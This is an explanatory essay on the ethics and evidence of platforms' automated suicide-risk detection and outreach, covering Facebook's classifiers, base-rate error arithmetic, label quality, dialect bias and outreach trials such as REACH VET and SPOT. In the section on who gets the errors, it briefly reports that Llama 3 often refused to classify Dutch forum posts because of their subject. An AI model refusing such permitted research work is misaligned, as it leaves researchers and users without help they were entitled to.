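# The ethics of automated outreach to at-risk users on online platforms

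## What does a platform do when it reaches out to a user at risk?

In automated outreach, an online service contacts a user, or someone else on the user's behalf, because its software flagged the user as at risk, not because the user asked for help. Social networks and chatbot services use it mostly for suicide and self-harm. Online gambling operators and companies that monitor school accounts run related systems. The contact can range from a helpline number on the screen to a police visit.

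Liu, Liu and colleagues argued in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* (2019) that much of suicide prevention depends on people coming forward, which many people with suicidal thoughts have little motivation to do. Some of them still write about their thoughts online. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Companies that already process such messages can search them for signs of danger, and several now do.

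### From a post to a response

Most of these systems follow the same steps. Software scores what a user writes and, if the score passes a threshold the company has set, flags the post, search, conversation or account as suggesting risk. A human reviewer may then look at the case before the platform responds. Escalation means moving from a mild response, such as showing a helpline, to a more intrusive one, such as alerting another person.

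Facebook described its own version in unusual detail in 2018. The company has since warned that the description may be out of date, but it shows what a score consists of.

Facebook had long relied on friends and relatives to report worrying posts, but many posts went unreported or were reported too slowly (Facebook, 2018). In late 2017 the company therefore announced, in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), that it would use software to look for such posts and live videos. Its engineers first tried a list of words and phrases that experts associated with suicide, but the list also matched ordinary exaggeration, such as a student's complaint about having so much homework that they want to kill themselves.

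Facebook's engineers turned instead to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The positive examples were posts that friends had reported and Facebook's reviewers had judged to express suicidal thoughts. There were few of these, and at first the engineers used all other posts on the site as negative examples. The resulting classifier flagged too many harmless posts to be useful to the reviewers, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018). The engineers then used a smaller set of negative examples, made up of posts that someone had reported and a reviewer had dismissed. Many of these were complaints about homework, and training on them taught the classifier to distinguish such complaints from the posts that had worried reviewers.

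The scoring itself had several layers:

- A text classifier cut each post into chunks of varying length. A chunk that appeared much more often in the positive examples received a high weight, and one that appeared much more often in the negative examples received a negative weight. Applying the weights to a new post gave a score for its likeness to the positive examples.
- A second classifier did the same for the comments under the post. Replies such as "Are you OK?" were a strong sign that friends were taking the post seriously.
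- A random forest then combined the two scores with other facts, among them the time of day, the day of the week and whether the post stood on the user's own timeline. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple tests; the program averages their results.

Later the engineers added neural networks, which can recognise that differently worded phrases have similar meanings. One was trained only on comments under posts that reviewers had referred for possible in-person help. Friends of people in imminent danger tended to write "Tell me where you are", while comments on less urgent posts were closer to "Call anytime". In the best-performing version, text accounted for about 80 per cent of the weighting and circumstances for the rest.

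A post with a high enough score went to a trained reviewer, as a friend's report did. If the reviewer thought the person might be at risk, Facebook showed that person helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend the next time they opened the site. In serious cases it could contact the local authorities. Card reported that by September 2018, software detection had led to more than 1,000 welfare checks, in which police or other responders visit a person to see whether they are safe.

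*Suicide prevention*, a page from Facebook's parent company, Meta, still describes the same basic process, in which software looks for worrying phrases and concerned comments, and people then review what it flags. Meta also uses AI to decide which reports its reviewers see first.

Chatbots have changed the evidence of risk available to a platform more than the procedure it follows. Friends can't comment on a private conversation, so the signal Facebook relied on most is missing. The platform instead has a long exchange with one person, and the danger may show only in the exchange as a whole. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. A chatbot also replies to the user, so it has already responded in some way before any separate system raises a flag.

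### The range of responses

The mildest response is a notice on the screen. In Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a small separate model scans conversations as they happen. Anthropic says that when this model detects possible suicidal thoughts, or even a fictional scene about suicide, a banner with helplines appears. The user can dismiss the banner, which hides it for about two hours. Ignoring it doesn't affect the user's account, and Anthropic passes nothing to the helplines, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*.

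A direct message can put the user in contact with a person. A volunteer network in China, called Tree Hole or Tree Hollow in English, has sent such messages since 2018. SHINE's *Tree Hollow* traces the network to Huang Zhisheng, a researcher who had found users leaving their own dark thoughts on the social media account of someone who had died by suicide. The network's program searches the social network Weibo for suicidal posts and alerts volunteers and psychological consultants, who write to the user. The South China Morning Post described one recipient, a man in his late twenties living alone, who had posted about his despair. A stranger wrote to ask whether he was OK and would like to talk. The message moved him, and the two became friends.

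*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a 2026 study of the mental health chatbot Sona, includes interviews with users whom a clinician had contacted because of their answers to a depression questionnaire. They appreciated hearing from a human being but reported surprise, even those who remembered reading that a clinician might get in touch. Researchers have studied outreach messages much less than helplines. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, three of which dealt with outreach messages.

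A platform can go further and alert someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets adult users choose a person in advance to receive a short alert if a reviewer confirms a serious concern. The alert includes none of the chat. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes how Instagram alerts parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm.

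The most intrusive response is to alert the emergency services. Meta does this when it learns of a post on Facebook or Instagram that suggests a credible risk of suicide. It did so more than 19,000 times worldwide in 2025, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), and it is building the means to do the same for conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Comparing this figure with the earlier count of 1,000 does not show how much the software's role has grown since 2018, because the earlier count covered only cases that software had detected, whereas the later one appears to cover every post Meta learned of, including those that friends reported. Neither figure measures how many of the people were in danger when responders arrived.

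Companies disagree about whether to refer self-harm cases to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI was not doing so, citing the private nature of conversations with ChatGPT (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025).

### False alarms and missed cases

A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the software flags someone who is not at the risk in question. A missed case, or false negative, is a person at risk whom the software did not flag, or whom it flagged but the platform failed to help.

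The same sentence can lead to a false alarm or a missed case. Suppose two students each post "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". One is complaining about an essay, while the other has been thinking about suicide for weeks and has phrased it as a joke. A classifier that uses only the text must give both posts the same score, so no threshold can classify both students correctly. If the score is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.5 flags both students, and the first flag is a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but misses the second student.

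Further signals help to some extent. Worried comments under the second post would raise its score, but only if the student has friends online who notice the post and don't take it for a joke. Facebook used dismissed reports as negative examples, which cut false alarms by training the classifier to treat complaints of this form as usually harmless. The same training makes it harder for the classifier to pick out the student who means it.

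Since some error is unavoidable, a company has to decide which kind it prefers. Anthropic would rather show its banner to people who do not need it than fail to offer help to someone who does. That is easy to defend when a false alarm requires only a click from the user. Meta makes the same choice about a much more serious step, having its reviewers alert the parent when a teenager's meaning in a chat with Meta AI is ambiguous.

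A platform can detect that a user is at risk and still fail to respond properly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. Users in distress who get no referral are missed cases as much as those the software never noticed. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its systems failed to block some material that they should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

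### What a flag is about

Platforms also scan for threats to other people, often with similar tools, and the two purposes are easy to confuse. When OpenAI's reviewers find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) criticises this figure because the company published no baseline for it. The referrals concerned possible violence, so they don't show how often the company acts on suicide risk. Sending responders to a suicidal user also needs a different justification from reporting a planned attack, which protects a third party. The platform is acting for the user's own good, possibly against the user's wishes, so it has to answer the charge of paternalism.

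A second possible confusion is between the distress a person expresses now and what that person will later do. Detection software mostly measures expressed distress. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of such software. Some compared people's posts with their answers to questionnaires about suicidal thoughts, and others asked trained coders, psychologists or psychiatrists to label the posts. The review warns against treating the detection of suicidal thoughts and behaviour as a prediction of death by suicide. Facebook's classifier had the same limit because its labels recorded how reviewers judged a post and contained no information about what later happened to the writer.

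García-Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that non-fatal suicide attempts may be as much as twenty times as common as suicide deaths. Many other people think about suicide without attempting it. A platform can therefore correctly detect that a user is distressed but wrongly conclude that they are in danger of attempting suicide that night. Distress is enough reason to show a helpline notice, but calling emergency services rests on a claim that the danger is imminent, and the words of a post may be weak evidence of that.

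### The ethical questions

*Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018) discusses the competing values that Facebook's staff saw in the design of their tool. The factual questions are how often flags are wrong, whether unrequested contact helps, and what harm it can do. According to the 2025 review *Digital Detection of Suicidal Ideation*, a false alarm can cause distress and breach a user's privacy, while a missed case can leave a vulnerable person without support. The review also found that studies deal inconsistently with consent and the right to opt out of monitoring. This raises the moral questions of what users must have agreed to before a company scans their messages for signs of risk, and when, if ever, it may send help to someone who has refused it. The answer may vary from person to person because suicides differ in their aims and meaning, which is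 the starting point of the handbook chapter *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*. It is also unclear whether a company that searches for people in danger owes more to those it overlooks than a company that never searched.

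## How often is a flag wrong?

Even a very accurate detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags if the risk it looks for is rare enough. Four quantities explain why:

- The base rate is the share of all users who are at the risk in question during a given period.
- Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the software flags. Computer scientists call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom the software leaves unflagged.
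- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in fact at risk. Computer scientists call it precision.

Engineers can measure sensitivity and specificity on a test set. Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the base rate, so the same software can do well in a psychiatric ward and badly on a social network.

### A worked example

OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The post gives no sensitivity or specificity for the company's detector, so suppose generous figures of 90 and 99 per cent. Among 1,000,000 users, the results would be:

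| | Signs of planning | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12 per cent. The detector errs on just 1 per cent of the users without signs of planning, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the correct flags by seven to one. The general formula is:

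positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Better sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 1,500 people, only 13 per cent of its flags would be right. Specificity would have to rise above 99.86 per cent for half the flags to be right at the original sensitivity.

The rarer the event, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. If the same detector looked for an event that affects 1 user in 10,000, then among a million users it would find 90 of the 100 affected and flag 9,999 others, so fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be right. OpenAI notes in a footnote that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

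The share of wrong flags also depends on the unit of analysis. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05 per cent of messages. At that rate, if the detector in the example were applied to single messages, about 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. Running a detector every week also creates more chances for error. If its errors were independent, about 41 per cent of the users who never showed signs of planning would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. Real errors probably cluster on people whose writing resembles the posts the detector looks for, so fewer people would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

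Human review can remove many of these errors. If reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the correct flags and dismiss 90 per cent of the false alarms, 1,215 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones remain, so 55 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. The reviewers would also dismiss the flags on 135 people who did show signs of planning, and the company would pay for more than 11,000 reviews a week for every million users.

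### Predictions from health records

Researchers have studied prediction most thoroughly in health records, where they can check whether a patient later self-harmed or died. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the algorithms flagged 45 to 46 per cent of the people who went on to self-harm or die by suicide, and 5 to 7 per cent of those who did not. About 94 per cent of flags were wrong when the target was suicide, and 83 per cent when it was self-harm.

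Sensitivity for self-harm reached 82 per cent in case-control studies, in which researchers select one group of people who have self-harmed and another who have not. Spittal and colleagues warn that this design overstates accuracy. Such studies often use groups of equal size, which creates an apparent base rate of 50 per cent.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how an algorithm of typical accuracy would perform in different populations. They used the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely an algorithm is to flag a person at risk than anyone else. It is calculated as sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The imaginary detector above has a ratio of 90, while the real algorithms averaged between 6.5 and 9.9. At a ratio of 10, among patients who had left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 66 per cent of flags for further self-harm within a year would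 be right. The figure falls to 17 per cent for suicide in the same patients and 0.1 per cent for suicide in the general population. They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate either to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment.

Belsher and colleagues found the same pattern in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). Most of the 64 models they reviewed were at least 80 per cent accurate overall, yet in most of them no more than 1 per cent of the flags for suicide death were right.

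Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) took a more favourable view in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They found 167 models, only 14 of which had been tested on new groups of patients. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias, but five models performed well in those tests. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as performing well. Spittal and colleagues stress the share of flags that are right, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues look at how well a model ranks people by risk and whether its predicted probabilities match what later happens. A model can rank people well and still produce mostly false alarms, because ranking quality does not depend on the base rate.

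### Detection in social media posts

The review of 18 social media models by García-Martínez and colleagues includes some much higher scores, but it rated 13 of the studies at high risk of bias, five at unclear risk and none at low risk. Four of the studies show how much the choice of data matters. The last column of the table shows each result recalculated for a base rate of 0.15 per cent, assuming sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

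| Data | Basis of the labels | Share at risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags right in the study | Flags right at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,306 texts from Twitter/X and collections of suicidal posts | Existing labels | about 50% | 99% | about 99% (calculated) | 99% | 11% |
| 3,238 Twitter users | Human annotators | 9% | 80% | 79% | 26% (calculated) | 0.6% |
| Images posted by 841 users | Clinical rating scale | 11% | 52% | 83% | 30% | 0.5% |
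| 142 Instagram users in Hawaii | Users' own answers | 23% | 52% | 92% | 65% | 1% |

The model in the first row looks almost perfect because half of the texts it was tested on were suicidal. On a real platform, where a much smaller share would be, the same model's precision could fall to about 11 per cent.

The recalculated figures may be too pessimistic, because specificity could be higher on ordinary traffic than in a study full of distressed users. Most posts are about everyday subjects such as football or dinner and are easy to dismiss. To test this, researchers would need a very large random sample of a platform's posts, since a small one would contain almost no one at risk.

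Two papers from September 2026 tested whether software can also grade how serious a post is. Both report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine sensitivity with positive predictive value.

For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist placed each post in one of four grades: a mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk, passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress, active thoughts with signs of planning, and a past or imminent attempt. OpenAI's moderation tool, which other companies can use to flag harmful content, scored 0.860 at separating the two higher grades from the two lower ones. But a program that flagged every post would have scored 0.79, because the higher grades made up 65 per cent of the posts.

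The tool did much worse at telling the four grades apart, with an average score of 0.395. It put 69 of the 123 planning posts in the attempt grade, along with 21 of the 54 posts that expressed passive thoughts or distress. A platform that relied on it could mistake someone who wishes they did not exist for someone in immediate danger. The best language model scored 0.562 when given the psychiatrist's definitions, but the comparison favours it because the same psychiatrist wrote its instructions and labelled the posts. Krishnan and colleagues also set the moderation tool's thresholds by hand. They warn against using their sample to estimate precision on a live platform, since every post came from a crisis forum.

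Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, used 1,635 posts by 153 authors from a public competition with a similar four-grade scale. Their system scored 0.8203 for risk level and came third of 53 teams overall. The two papers' scores are not comparable because the competition gave more weight to common grades, and only 7 per cent of its posts described an attempt, against 41 per cent in the other sample. Shelat and colleagues also tested 31 standard techniques for improving such systems, and only five brought reliable gains. They kept each author's posts together in either the training set or the test set, to prevent the software from scoring well by recognising near copies of posts it had already seen.

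### What the labels record

All these scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels are uncertain. Shelat and colleagues found 163 pairs of almost identical posts. In about one in 15 of these pairs, the annotators had given the two posts different risk levels, so no program that reads only the text could have matched both. The psychiatrist in Krishnan and colleagues' study saw a single post by each writer, without an interview, a medical history or any information about what happened next.

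Medical notes have similar problems. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset of 12,759 hospital notes that researchers use to train detection software. One annotator had labelled the notes, and a physician had independently reviewed 2.6 per cent of them. Of the passages labelled as showing present suicidal thoughts, 27.8 per cent contained references to the past. Garg and colleagues expect a classifier trained on these notes to flag too many mentions of past episodes, though they did not train one. On a social network, such a classifier might flag someone who is describing their recovery.

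A program could therefore match every label and still be wrong about the writer, because the annotators may have misjudged the person too.

### Ideation, attempt and death

Suicidal thoughts, or ideation, only weakly predict suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. About 60 per cent of those who died had not expressed such thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them. Among people outside psychiatric care, the figure was 78 per cent, and only 0.3 per cent of those who had expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide.

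The results varied widely between studies, which followed people for nine years on average, far longer than the hours or days relevant to a platform. People may also write things online that they would not tell a doctor. Even so, the figures give little reason to treat the absence of a suicidal post as a sign of safety.

How often a flag is wrong also depends heavily on whether it is meant to predict suicide attempts or deaths. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), Simon and colleagues found that, of patients with risk scores in the top 5 per cent after a visit to a mental health specialist, 5.4 per cent attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26 per cent died by suicide. The same flag was about twenty times as likely to be right about an attempt as about a death.

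Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Signs*, compared detection with prediction on a Dutch help forum for 12- to 18-year-olds. Their best detector found 91 per cent of the posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 92 per cent of its flags were right. They also trained a model to predict which users would later write such a post, based on their earlier activity. It found 71 per cent of these users, but only 10 per cent of its flags were right. The study did not track whether users attempted suicide.

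### Who gets the errors

An average can hide large differences between languages and groups. Blum and colleagues also tried Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, on the Dutch posts without special training. It found 34 per cent of the suicidal posts when given short instructions in English, but only 2 per cent when the instructions were in Dutch. The model often refused to answer because of the subject, which explains part of the failure. The detector that found 91 per cent was the same model after training on labelled posts from the forum.

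A 2024 study by Haroz and colleagues, included in Spittal and colleagues' review, examined a model that used health records to flag patients in an American Indian health service. Among flagged patients, 2.5 per cent self-harmed within 90 days, compared with 1.9 per cent of all patients, so clinicians learned almost nothing from a flag.

Evidence on dialect comes mostly from tasks related to suicide-risk detection. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion-recognition software on tweets in African American Vernacular English, with labels from African Americans fluent in the dialect. One popular program had a false positive rate for anger of 60 per cent on these tweets, against 25 per cent on General American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as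 offensive. Software that detects suicide risk might mistake a familiar exaggeration for a threat of self-harm, or miss despair by reading it as anger.

In health screening, *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) found false alarm rates of 12 to 16 per cent for people who spoke only English and 28 to 37 per cent for multilingual speakers.

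Researchers often lack the data to check for such gaps in suicide detection. Only eight of the 18 social media studies that García-Martínez and colleagues reviewed reported basic demographic information. Where studies reported gender, women usually outnumbered men, although men die by suicide considerably more often. In the hospital notes that Garg and colleagues examined, each non-White group had at most 22 admissions, too few to analyze most groups separately.

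One partial remedy, proposed in *HALF* (2025), is to change only the stated gender, ethnicity or age in a post and see whether the prediction shifts. This can show whether a model reacts to a stated identity, but it won't find errors caused by dialect, because the rest of the wording stays the same.

Even if a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups, its flags will be right less often in the group with the lower base rate. If the base rates were 0.3 per cent and 0.1 per cent, 21 per cent of flags from the detector in the worked example would be right in the first group and 8 per cent in the second.

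### Does it matter if most flags are wrong?

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a low positive predictive value may be acceptable if a flag does the person no harm and the help offered has other benefits. Fazel has helped develop suicide prediction models. Their paper cites a cost-effectiveness study of American primary care, in which doctors would use a model to choose patients for safety planning and follow-up phone calls. At a specificity of 95 per cent, the programme would be worth its cost if at least 0.8 per cent of flags correctly predicted a suicide attempt, or at least 0.07 per cent correctly predicted a death by suicide.

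Spittal and colleagues' figure for suicide in the general population, 0.1 per cent, is above the second of these thresholds. The two sides can therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a flag is useful. However, the thresholds were calculated for patients who already have a doctor, and they hold only if the calls help.

A false alarm may also reach someone who needs support. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* (2020) found that most of the patients its model wrongly flagged had many strong risk factors, and recommended outreach to them too. This is a good reason to use a response that would suit anyone in distress, but it does not show that these patients were about to attempt suicide.

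Spittal and colleagues have a different objection. When a system fails to flag more than half of those who will self-harm or die, using it to allocate help leaves most of them without any. They would rather offer an assessment and aftercare to every patient a hospital treats for self-harm. Similarly, a platform could offer its mildest response to all users by making helplines easy to find.

None of these arguments covers the most intrusive responses. If the company in the worked example sent the police to everyone it flagged, officers would visit 9,985 people who had shown no signs of planning suicide.

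## Does unrequested contact help?

To judge whether contact helps, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Software flags people when their posts or medical records look worst, and many of them would feel better a few weeks later even if nobody wrote to them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A platform that measured users' distress on the day of a flag and again a month later would therefore probably record an improvement even if its message had done nothing. The best safeguard is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who receives the contact.

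Few such trials have taken place on online platforms. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, which write to their own patients.

### Caring contacts

Caring contacts are short, supportive messages that a health service sends at intervals, usually after a crisis, without asking for anything in return. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention*, the plan for a new trial, has a sample message that includes the line "We care about your well-being" and points to some free resources.

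The best-known early trial is Motto and Bostrom's, from 2001. According to *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), pioneering work showed that simple follow-up letters significantly reduced suicide deaths. The paper's meta-analysis combined 33 randomised trials of brief help for adults who had attempted suicide. People who received the help had 28 per cent lower odds of another attempt (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 46 per cent). If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, that reduction would bring the number down to about 11.

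Suicidal thoughts also eased slightly, though the effect faded with time. The trials that measured self-harm or later use of mental health services were too few and too inconsistent to show an effect. When Homan and colleagues adjusted the result for suicide attempts to account for unfavourable trials that might have gone unpublished, the reduction shrank to 16 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. However, they consider this adjustment unreliable when trials differ as much as these did.

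A platform can't assume that its messages would work as well as this average. Of the 36 trials in the review, 17 tested brief psychotherapy, typically about five sessions of 80 minutes each. Only 11 tested letters, postcards, phone calls or similar contacts, and one of the 36 used digital technology. The review has no separate estimate of how such contacts affect attempts. It lists seven of the 11 as not effective, although some of those trials were small enough to miss a real benefit.

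*Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes*, a September 2026 paper on caring contacts, gives a more favourable summary. In the more than four decades of research it describes, the most consistent finding is a lower risk of suicide attempts. But most trials recruited people already receiving crisis or mental health care, and researchers still don't know why the messages work. A common hypothesis is that they make people feel more connected to others. If so, the sender probably matters. A note from a company whose software scanned someone's posts may not have the same effect as one from the ward that recently treated them.

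The new trial mentioned above should more closely resemble outreach by a platform, because a health insurer will use data on releases from jail to decide whom to contact, rather than contacting people after they visit a doctor.

### A model that prompts clinicians to call

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has run REACH VET, a programme that scores patients' health records every month and flags the 0.1 per cent at each facility with the highest predicted suicide risk. A coordinator then informs the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. Staff open the conversation by mentioning the raised risk, offering resources and asking for the veteran's own views (Government Executive, 2025). The programme has flagged more than 130,000 veterans, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

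In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared four groups of patients, 173,313 people in all, without randomising them. Two groups came from the programme's first two years, one of flagged patients and one of patients whose scores fell just short of the threshold. The other two were the equivalent groups from 2014 and 2015, whom the researchers identified by running the algorithm on old records.

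The figures for suicide attempts show why the study needed all four groups. Among flagged patients, the share with a recorded attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before it. Among patients just below the threshold, it fell by 4 points, a difference of 6. Before the programme existed, the corresponding falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. Subtracting that 4 from the 6 leaves only 2 points that can be credited to REACH VET, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited it with all 10.

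Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate from 2 points to 5. *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives the adjusted figure. McCarthy and colleagues also found that the groups' trends differed slightly before anyone was flagged, which makes the size of the effect less certain.

The programme had modest effects on care. Over six months, flagged patients completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments each than expected and had 0.08 fewer psychiatric admissions. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to receive a new safety plan (a written list of personal warning signs, ways of coping and people to turn to). These averages cover everyone flagged, including patients nobody reached. In December 2018 clinicians tried to contact 86 per cent of newly flagged patients and reached 71 per cent of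 those, or about six in ten of everyone newly flagged.

McCarthy and colleagues found no difference in deaths within six months. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no clear effect on suicide. Their estimates ranged from a 25 per cent higher risk at 12 months to an 8 per cent lower risk at 24 months, all compatible with no effect.

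This does not show that the programme fails to prevent suicides. Dent and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 per cent difference in suicide risk over a year, but they had 247,481 observations for that period. They also suggest that outreach may work less well for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older than those who survive an attempt and are more often men. The US Congress has encouraged the department to use predictive modelling for suicide prevention. The evidence supports a benefit for care and perhaps a reduction in attempts, but not yet a reduction in deaths.

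### The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial

A much larger randomised trial than those of caring contacts had a worse result. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, studied 18,882 adult outpatients in four American health systems. All had reported on a routine depression questionnaire that they had suicidal thoughts on more than half of days or nearly every day. A computer picked them out from their records and assigned them at random, before anyone had asked them to take part, to one of three groups:

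- **Usual care.** These patients continued with whatever treatment they had. The researchers never contacted them.
- **Care management.** A care manager wrote regularly through the health system's messaging service, assessed the patient's suicide risk and recommended follow-up to the patient's own clinicians.
- **Skills training.** An online course taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action", which means acting against the urge that an emotion produces. A coach sent encouragement and reminders.

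The slides of a talk by Simon and Shortreed (2021), *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, describe invitations that expressed concern for the patient and explained that the programme was voluntary. Patients who did not answer got a reminder after three days, and staff repeated the process four and eight weeks later. About 44 per cent of patients invited to each programme never responded. About 31 per cent took part in care management at some point, and 39 per cent in skills training.

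Over the following 18 months, 3.1 per cent of the usual-care group harmed themselves, fatally or not, compared with 3.3 per cent of patients offered care management and 3.9 per cent of those offered skills training, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). The difference for care management could be due to chance, since the data were compatible with anything from a 16 per cent reduction in risk to a 37 per cent increase. Skills training raised the risk by 29 per cent, with a range from 2 to 64 per cent, or about eight more people harming themselves for every 1,000 offered the course. Across the three groups, 45 people died by self-harm, too few to show an effect on deaths.

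These figures include everyone assigned to a programme, whether or not they took part. This is the right comparison for a platform, which can choose whom to contact but not who responds.

### Why might the offer of skills training have led to more self-harm?

The course may have changed how often doctors recorded self-harm without changing how often patients harmed themselves. Someone in touch with a coach might be more willing to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. Simon and Shortreed had planned two checks for this. The first counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, where patients have less choice about seeking care. The estimated increase was 34 per cent, about as large as before, but with fewer events it was no longer statistically significant. The second added injuries and poisonings that doctors had not originally recorded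 as self-harm, and the increase fell to 17 per cent, which was also not significant. Neither check rules out a recording effect, though the first gives it little support.

Chance is another possibility, because the lower end of the range is close to zero. The trial's safety monitoring shows how hard such a signal is to interpret. An ethics board had ruled that interim checks could not use the records of people who actively refused a programme. The last interim check showed a possible increase in risk, but it fell below the warning threshold once the programmers included the refusers, and the trial continued. Refusers had the lowest risk of self-harm in both programmes. Leaving them out made the programmes look more dangerous, because people in the usual-care group had nothing to refuse and so no similar people were left out of that group.

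If the increase was real, early dropout may help explain it. The highest rates of self-harm were among patients who started a programme and stopped within three months. About 26 per cent of everyone assigned to skills training did so, compared with 5 per cent of those assigned to care management. Perhaps some patients tried the exercises while in acute distress, found that they didn't help and felt more hopeless. But the patients who were already most distressed may also have been the most likely to stop. That would explain the high rate among patients who stopped early, but not the higher rate in the skills group as a whole, since randomisation should have given each group a similar share of very distressed patients.

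The course was also a heavily reduced version of DBT. Full DBT includes individual and group therapy, and it has reduced repeat self-harm among people who volunteered for research. The online version had four skills, some videos and written messages from a coach. Simon told the Collaboratory that without real-time feedback, a team cannot know how a patient is receiving a message, and that teams should stop contacting anyone who finds the contact unhelpful.

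Finally, the patients may have had little to gain. *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, a summary by the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, points out that all of them already had access to specialist mental health care, and that results might differ for people without it. Many social network users have no such care, so a message could help them more, but they also have no clinician who might notice if it made them worse.

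Simon and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric News (2022), that these low-intensity programmes had no benefit over usual care, especially when offered to everyone who reported frequent suicidal thoughts. They do not take this as an argument against identifying and acting on suicide risk. Platforms mostly have low-intensity help to offer, and they offer it to an even broader population. The trial does not show that a helpline notice is harmful, but a company cannot assume that a kindly worded, voluntary offer is safe just because it requires little of the user.

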